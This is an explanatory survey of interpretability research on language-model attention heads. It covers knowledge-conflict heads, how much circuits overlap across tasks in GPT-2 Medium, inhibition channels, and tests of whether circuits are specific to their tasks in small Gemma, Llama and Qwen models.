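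The topics also explain part of the original success. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many products in them, such as the Honda Aviator, have names that contain the right answer. After the change to heads 10.7 and 11.10, true answers outnumbered planted ones in only three subject areas, all related to vehicles or technology. Rewording the prompts as questions, without changing GPT-2 Small's heads, raised its share of true answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as the intervention had achieved on the original wording.

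### Heads that switch roles

In all these experiments the false claim is one short sentence. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when a coherent paragraph supports the claim. They removed one head at a time from Gemma-2b, a small Google model. For a one-sentence conflict about capitals, they listed the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer, which makes them memory heads by the definition used so far. When the conflict was a paragraph, removing two of these four heads lowered that probability instead. Removing head 9.3, for example, raised it by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

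Another problem was that removing more heads did not always work better. For paragraph conflicts, the probability of the true answer was 0.03 in the unaltered model. Removing the best single head raised it to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing early heads may change how later ones behave.

Li and colleagues designed a method to address both problems. They kept only heads whose effect had the same direction in every type of conflict. They then ran the model twice, saving these heads' outputs in an unaltered first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. Across six kinds of facts, the share of questions for which Gemma-2b gave the true answer rose from 11.3% to 75.3% for one-sentence conflicts and from 0.2% to 73.4% for paragraphs. A version with only one run reached 59.4% and 52.7%. Li and colleagues chose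 the heads using only questions about capitals, but the method also worked for athletes, authors and companies. Small sets of heads can therefore control this behavior across subjects, even though a single head's role depends on the prompt.

The choice between memory and context may also be easier to find outside individual heads. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, say the interventions by Yu and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues showed "limited bidirectional control". They trained versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 to follow instructions to either ignore the context or use only the context, and compared the models' internal vectors under the two instructions. In each model they found a single direction, in one layer, that encoded whether the model would answer from memory or context. Changing the vector's position along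 this direction shifted answers toward either source. The same change also worked in models of the same family without the extra training, including on prompts with no such instruction.

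## Does a circuit found on one task also serve another, and does this hold in larger models?

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 Small are involved in both indirect object identification and the choice between a fact and a planted answer. Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks step by step in GPT-2 Medium to see whether most of a circuit can recur in this way.

GPT-2 Small does poorly on the second task, so they used GPT-2 Medium and first had to check that it also has the indirect object circuit. It gave the right name the higher score in all 1,000 test sentences, and path patching found the same kinds of heads, though one works differently. The negative mover heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the right name, whereas head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model answer correctly. Head 19.1 had a larger direct effect on the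 answer than any other head.

### Names and colored objects

The second task, Colored Objects, resembles the color questions from the vector arithmetic paper. A prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what color one of them is. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

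In both tasks, the model must choose among candidates in the prompt, and a repeated word is the clue. In the name task, the repeated word is the name to avoid. In the color question, the repeated word is "pencil", and the answer is next to its first occurrence.

| Step | Indirect object identification | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads | Mostly the same heads |
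| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 mark the name to avoid | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads such as 15.14 and 16.15 | Mostly the same heads |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | Head 19.1 has almost no effect |

The content gatherer heads attend from the last token to the question, mainly to "pencil" and "color". When Merullo and colleagues blocked that attention, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

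To measure the overlap, they kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage of path patching. The two circuits together contain 32 heads, and 25 of these (78%) are in both. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head belong only to the name circuit, and three content gatherer heads belong only to the color circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so random sets of the same sizes, 29 and 28, would share about two (29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1).

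Two circuits could easily overlap more than chance predicts, since some heads might matter for almost any task. Merullo and colleagues therefore traced two more circuits in the same model. In the Greater Than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Feedforward layers do most of the comparing. Only three of the circuit's 18 components (17%) also belong to the name circuit, and four (22%) belong to the color circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital has 16 components and shares four (25%), all of them mover heads, with both the name and color circuits. These percentages are shares of the new circuit's components. The 78% is a share of all components in either circuit, and by that measure these overlaps would be only 7% to 10%.

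So running in the same model is not enough to make the circuits for two tasks overlap by 78%. But Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as the name task, so we can't expect the same overlap for an arbitrary pair of tasks.

The capitals circuit resembles the account by Geva and colleagues, in which attention heads extract the capital. But in the same model, a feedforward layer turned Poland into Warsaw when the prompt included a solved example. The prompts used to find the capitals circuit had no such example, which may explain the difference. Some of the circuit's heads may also copy only the country, leaving later feedforward layers to turn it into the capital, since path patching normally counts what those layers do to a head's output as part of the head's effect.

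### Repairing the color circuit

The inhibition heads are also active on color questions, but they spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the solved example. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the model would do better if these heads behaved as they do in the name task. They forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend from the last token to the two wrong colors, with half their attention on each.

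Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head (19.1) gave 78.1%. The intervention is not a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know which colors are wrong. The gain from head 19.1 is unsurprising because the head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers should help on almost any task.

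The inhibition heads are a better test because in the name task they work mainly through the mover heads. If the same connection exists here, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colors. Their attention to those colors fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, their attention to the right color rose by 2.7 points, and their contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. Head 12.3 also directly lowers the scores of colors, but too little to explain the gain.

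This is better evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap because it tests how the heads work together, not only which heads the two circuits share. But it shows what the inhibition heads can do on color questions when someone sets their attention by hand, and the unaltered model doesn't use them that way. Merullo and colleagues suspect that these heads run too early. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may run before the last token's vector clearly indicates which object the question is about.

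### What passes between the heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the inhibition signal itself, mostly in GPT-2 Small. They split each head's weights into single directions, as Yu and colleagues had done for head 15.7, which gave 64 pieces per head. They then scored how strongly each piece feeds into a later head:

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the piece, W₂ is the matrix through which the later head reads its input, and ‖W‖ is the size of a matrix. The score was too noisy to pick out pairs of whole heads known to interact, but it was much clearer for pieces. One piece of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average on its connection to mover head 9.9. Duplicate token head 3.0 reaches the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces. The method did not find such a narrow channel between the heads that attend to the previous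 token and the induction heads.

Pushing the output of head 8.10 one way along its single direction made the mover head attend less to the first name, and pushing it the other way made the mover head attend less to the second, whatever the names were. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that the signal mostly encodes position. Swapping only the inhibition channels between two similar prompts removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name, but changed the answer in only 35% of cases.

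One direction can't single out every item in a longer list. The researchers tested this with prompts that name several objects, repeat all but one in a different order, and leave the model to supply the missing one. In a space spanned by three of the inhibition directions, each position in the list had its own region. These regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects, which may be one reason GPT-2 Small does badly on long lists. Setting the three directions to suit the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four.

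The experimenter again has to know the answer, and the researchers designed the task to activate the inhibition heads. In ordinary web text, which wasn't designed to activate them, the heads were active mainly in lists and other places where the model should not repeat itself. For example, they attended from a comma back to earlier items. This suggests that the mechanism has uses beyond the tasks researchers picked for it. It is harder to look for in newer models, because the score doesn't work for queries and keys when a model encodes position by rotating them, as most now do.

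### Larger models and other families

For GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, Merullo and colleagues compared only the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. In GPT-2 Large, five heads were the same, which is far above chance, since two random sets of ten out of 720 heads would usually share none. In GPT-2 XL, none were the same, and the ten heads for color questions were about seven layers earlier on average than the ten for names. Even so, five of GPT-2 XL's ten name heads had the same function on both tasks, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head.

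Merullo and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater number of paths through a larger model. If they are right, a researcher who knows one circuit in GPT-2 XL can guess what kinds of heads the next one will contain, but must still find them. Each new circuit would be easier to understand, but researchers would still have to catalog nearly as many.

The kinds of attention heads that matter for a task may differ between model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested the name task in three models of about a billion parameters each, and a different type of head mattered most in each. A head can evidently attend like a name mover without performing a name mover's function, since removing such heads from one of the models *raised* its accuracy by 7 percentage points. Removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered the same model's accuracy by 82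 points.

### Does removing a circuit harm only its own task?

Two tasks may share a component because they use the same procedure, or because every task needs that component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, cite the 78% overlap as a result that doesn't distinguish these cases. To test for the difference, they remove a task's circuit and compare the loss of accuracy with the average loss on the same task from removing other tasks' circuits. They call the difference between the two losses the specificity gap. A gap near zero means that removing the task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit does on average.

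Li and Subramani ran the test on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colored objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had at most 4 billion parameters. Path patching would have been too slow, so they used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the importance of every part of the model from gradients. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and feedforward layers as the parts, and once with the individual neurons inside feedforward layers.

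| Parts | Method | Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feedforward layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and feedforward layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers were stable from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Addition was a partial exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy when the components in its circuit but not in another task's were removed, compared with 25% for the other tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but very few neurons recurred across examples, so these circuits hardly describe the task as a whole. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tried features, which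 are directions that a separate network learns to extract from the model's vectors. Features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

This is only limited evidence against Merullo and colleagues, because they counted only attention heads, while 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B were feedforward layers. Of the other three, all attention heads, one mostly attended to the very first token, which usually means that a head is doing little, and two attended to relevant words whatever the task. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for a typical example included 20 to 24 of the model's 26 feedforward layers. Removing nearly all of them would ruin any task, so a gap near zero is almost unavoidable there.

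Feedforward layers don't explain everything, however. With RelP, 61% to 82% of the components in Qwen3-4B's circuits were attention heads, and the gap was still −1.0 points. But removing those circuits did little more harm than removing the same number of random components, so they may not include the components the tasks depend on. Nearly all of RelP's average gap of 5.4 points came from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. The methods also find different circuits. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two *different* tasks shared 56%. So an overlap between two tasks' circuits means little unless one knows how the researchers found them.

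The Greater Than and capitals circuits give Merullo and colleagues some evidence that not every task needs the 25 shared heads. If every task did, those two circuits should have contained most of these heads, but they contained at most four. The circuit reuse paper doesn't include a removal test, which would remove the name circuit from GPT-2 Medium and measure whether performance drops more on color questions than on Greater Than.

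Li and Subramani also suggest a more favorable reading: training may lead models to develop general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and models may generalize partly by applying these to new problems. Shared components would then be worth studying for their own sake. But editing a shared component to change one behavior would still be likely to affect the other tasks that use it. Whether the pattern holds in models above 4 billion parameters, or on tasks that take several steps, remains open.

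### The same head in different tasks

Other studies also find shared parts, to varying degrees. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small model on ten ways of editing strings. The circuit for repeating strings could also copy them with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat them. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads that most promote copying an irrelevant answer from the prompt. A search across 19 relations shared about 33 heads on average with a search on a single relation, against about six expected by chance. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only strings of symbols. Removing those heads lowered accuracy on a task with English sentences by 8.2 points, compared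 with 0.8 for random heads.

A shared head does not necessarily do the same thing each time. In a later study from Pavlick's group, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at heads whose output decodes to a description of the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, head 16.25 produces words like "cities" when the model has to name a capital and words like "companies" when it has to name a product's maker. On average, 73% of such heads for a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or solved examples. The heads' outputs were also interchangeable between the two prompt styles. Outputs from a related task did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks shared some of the heads.

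Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, showed that a head's role can change quickly. Their prompts listed three numbered facts about which points in a network are connected, and asked about the first or the second. Without changing the written question, they added a fixed vector to the residual stream at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. This made the models answer about the other fact in all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Two later heads that they tracked then responded mainly to the newly selected fact. In Gemma, that fact's share of the response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other.

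A head that copies whatever earlier components direct it to would behave this way, so the result is consistent with a shared operation applied to different content. But neither head accounted for much of the switch. Restoring one head's original output reversed less than 2% of the shift that the added vector had caused in the answer.
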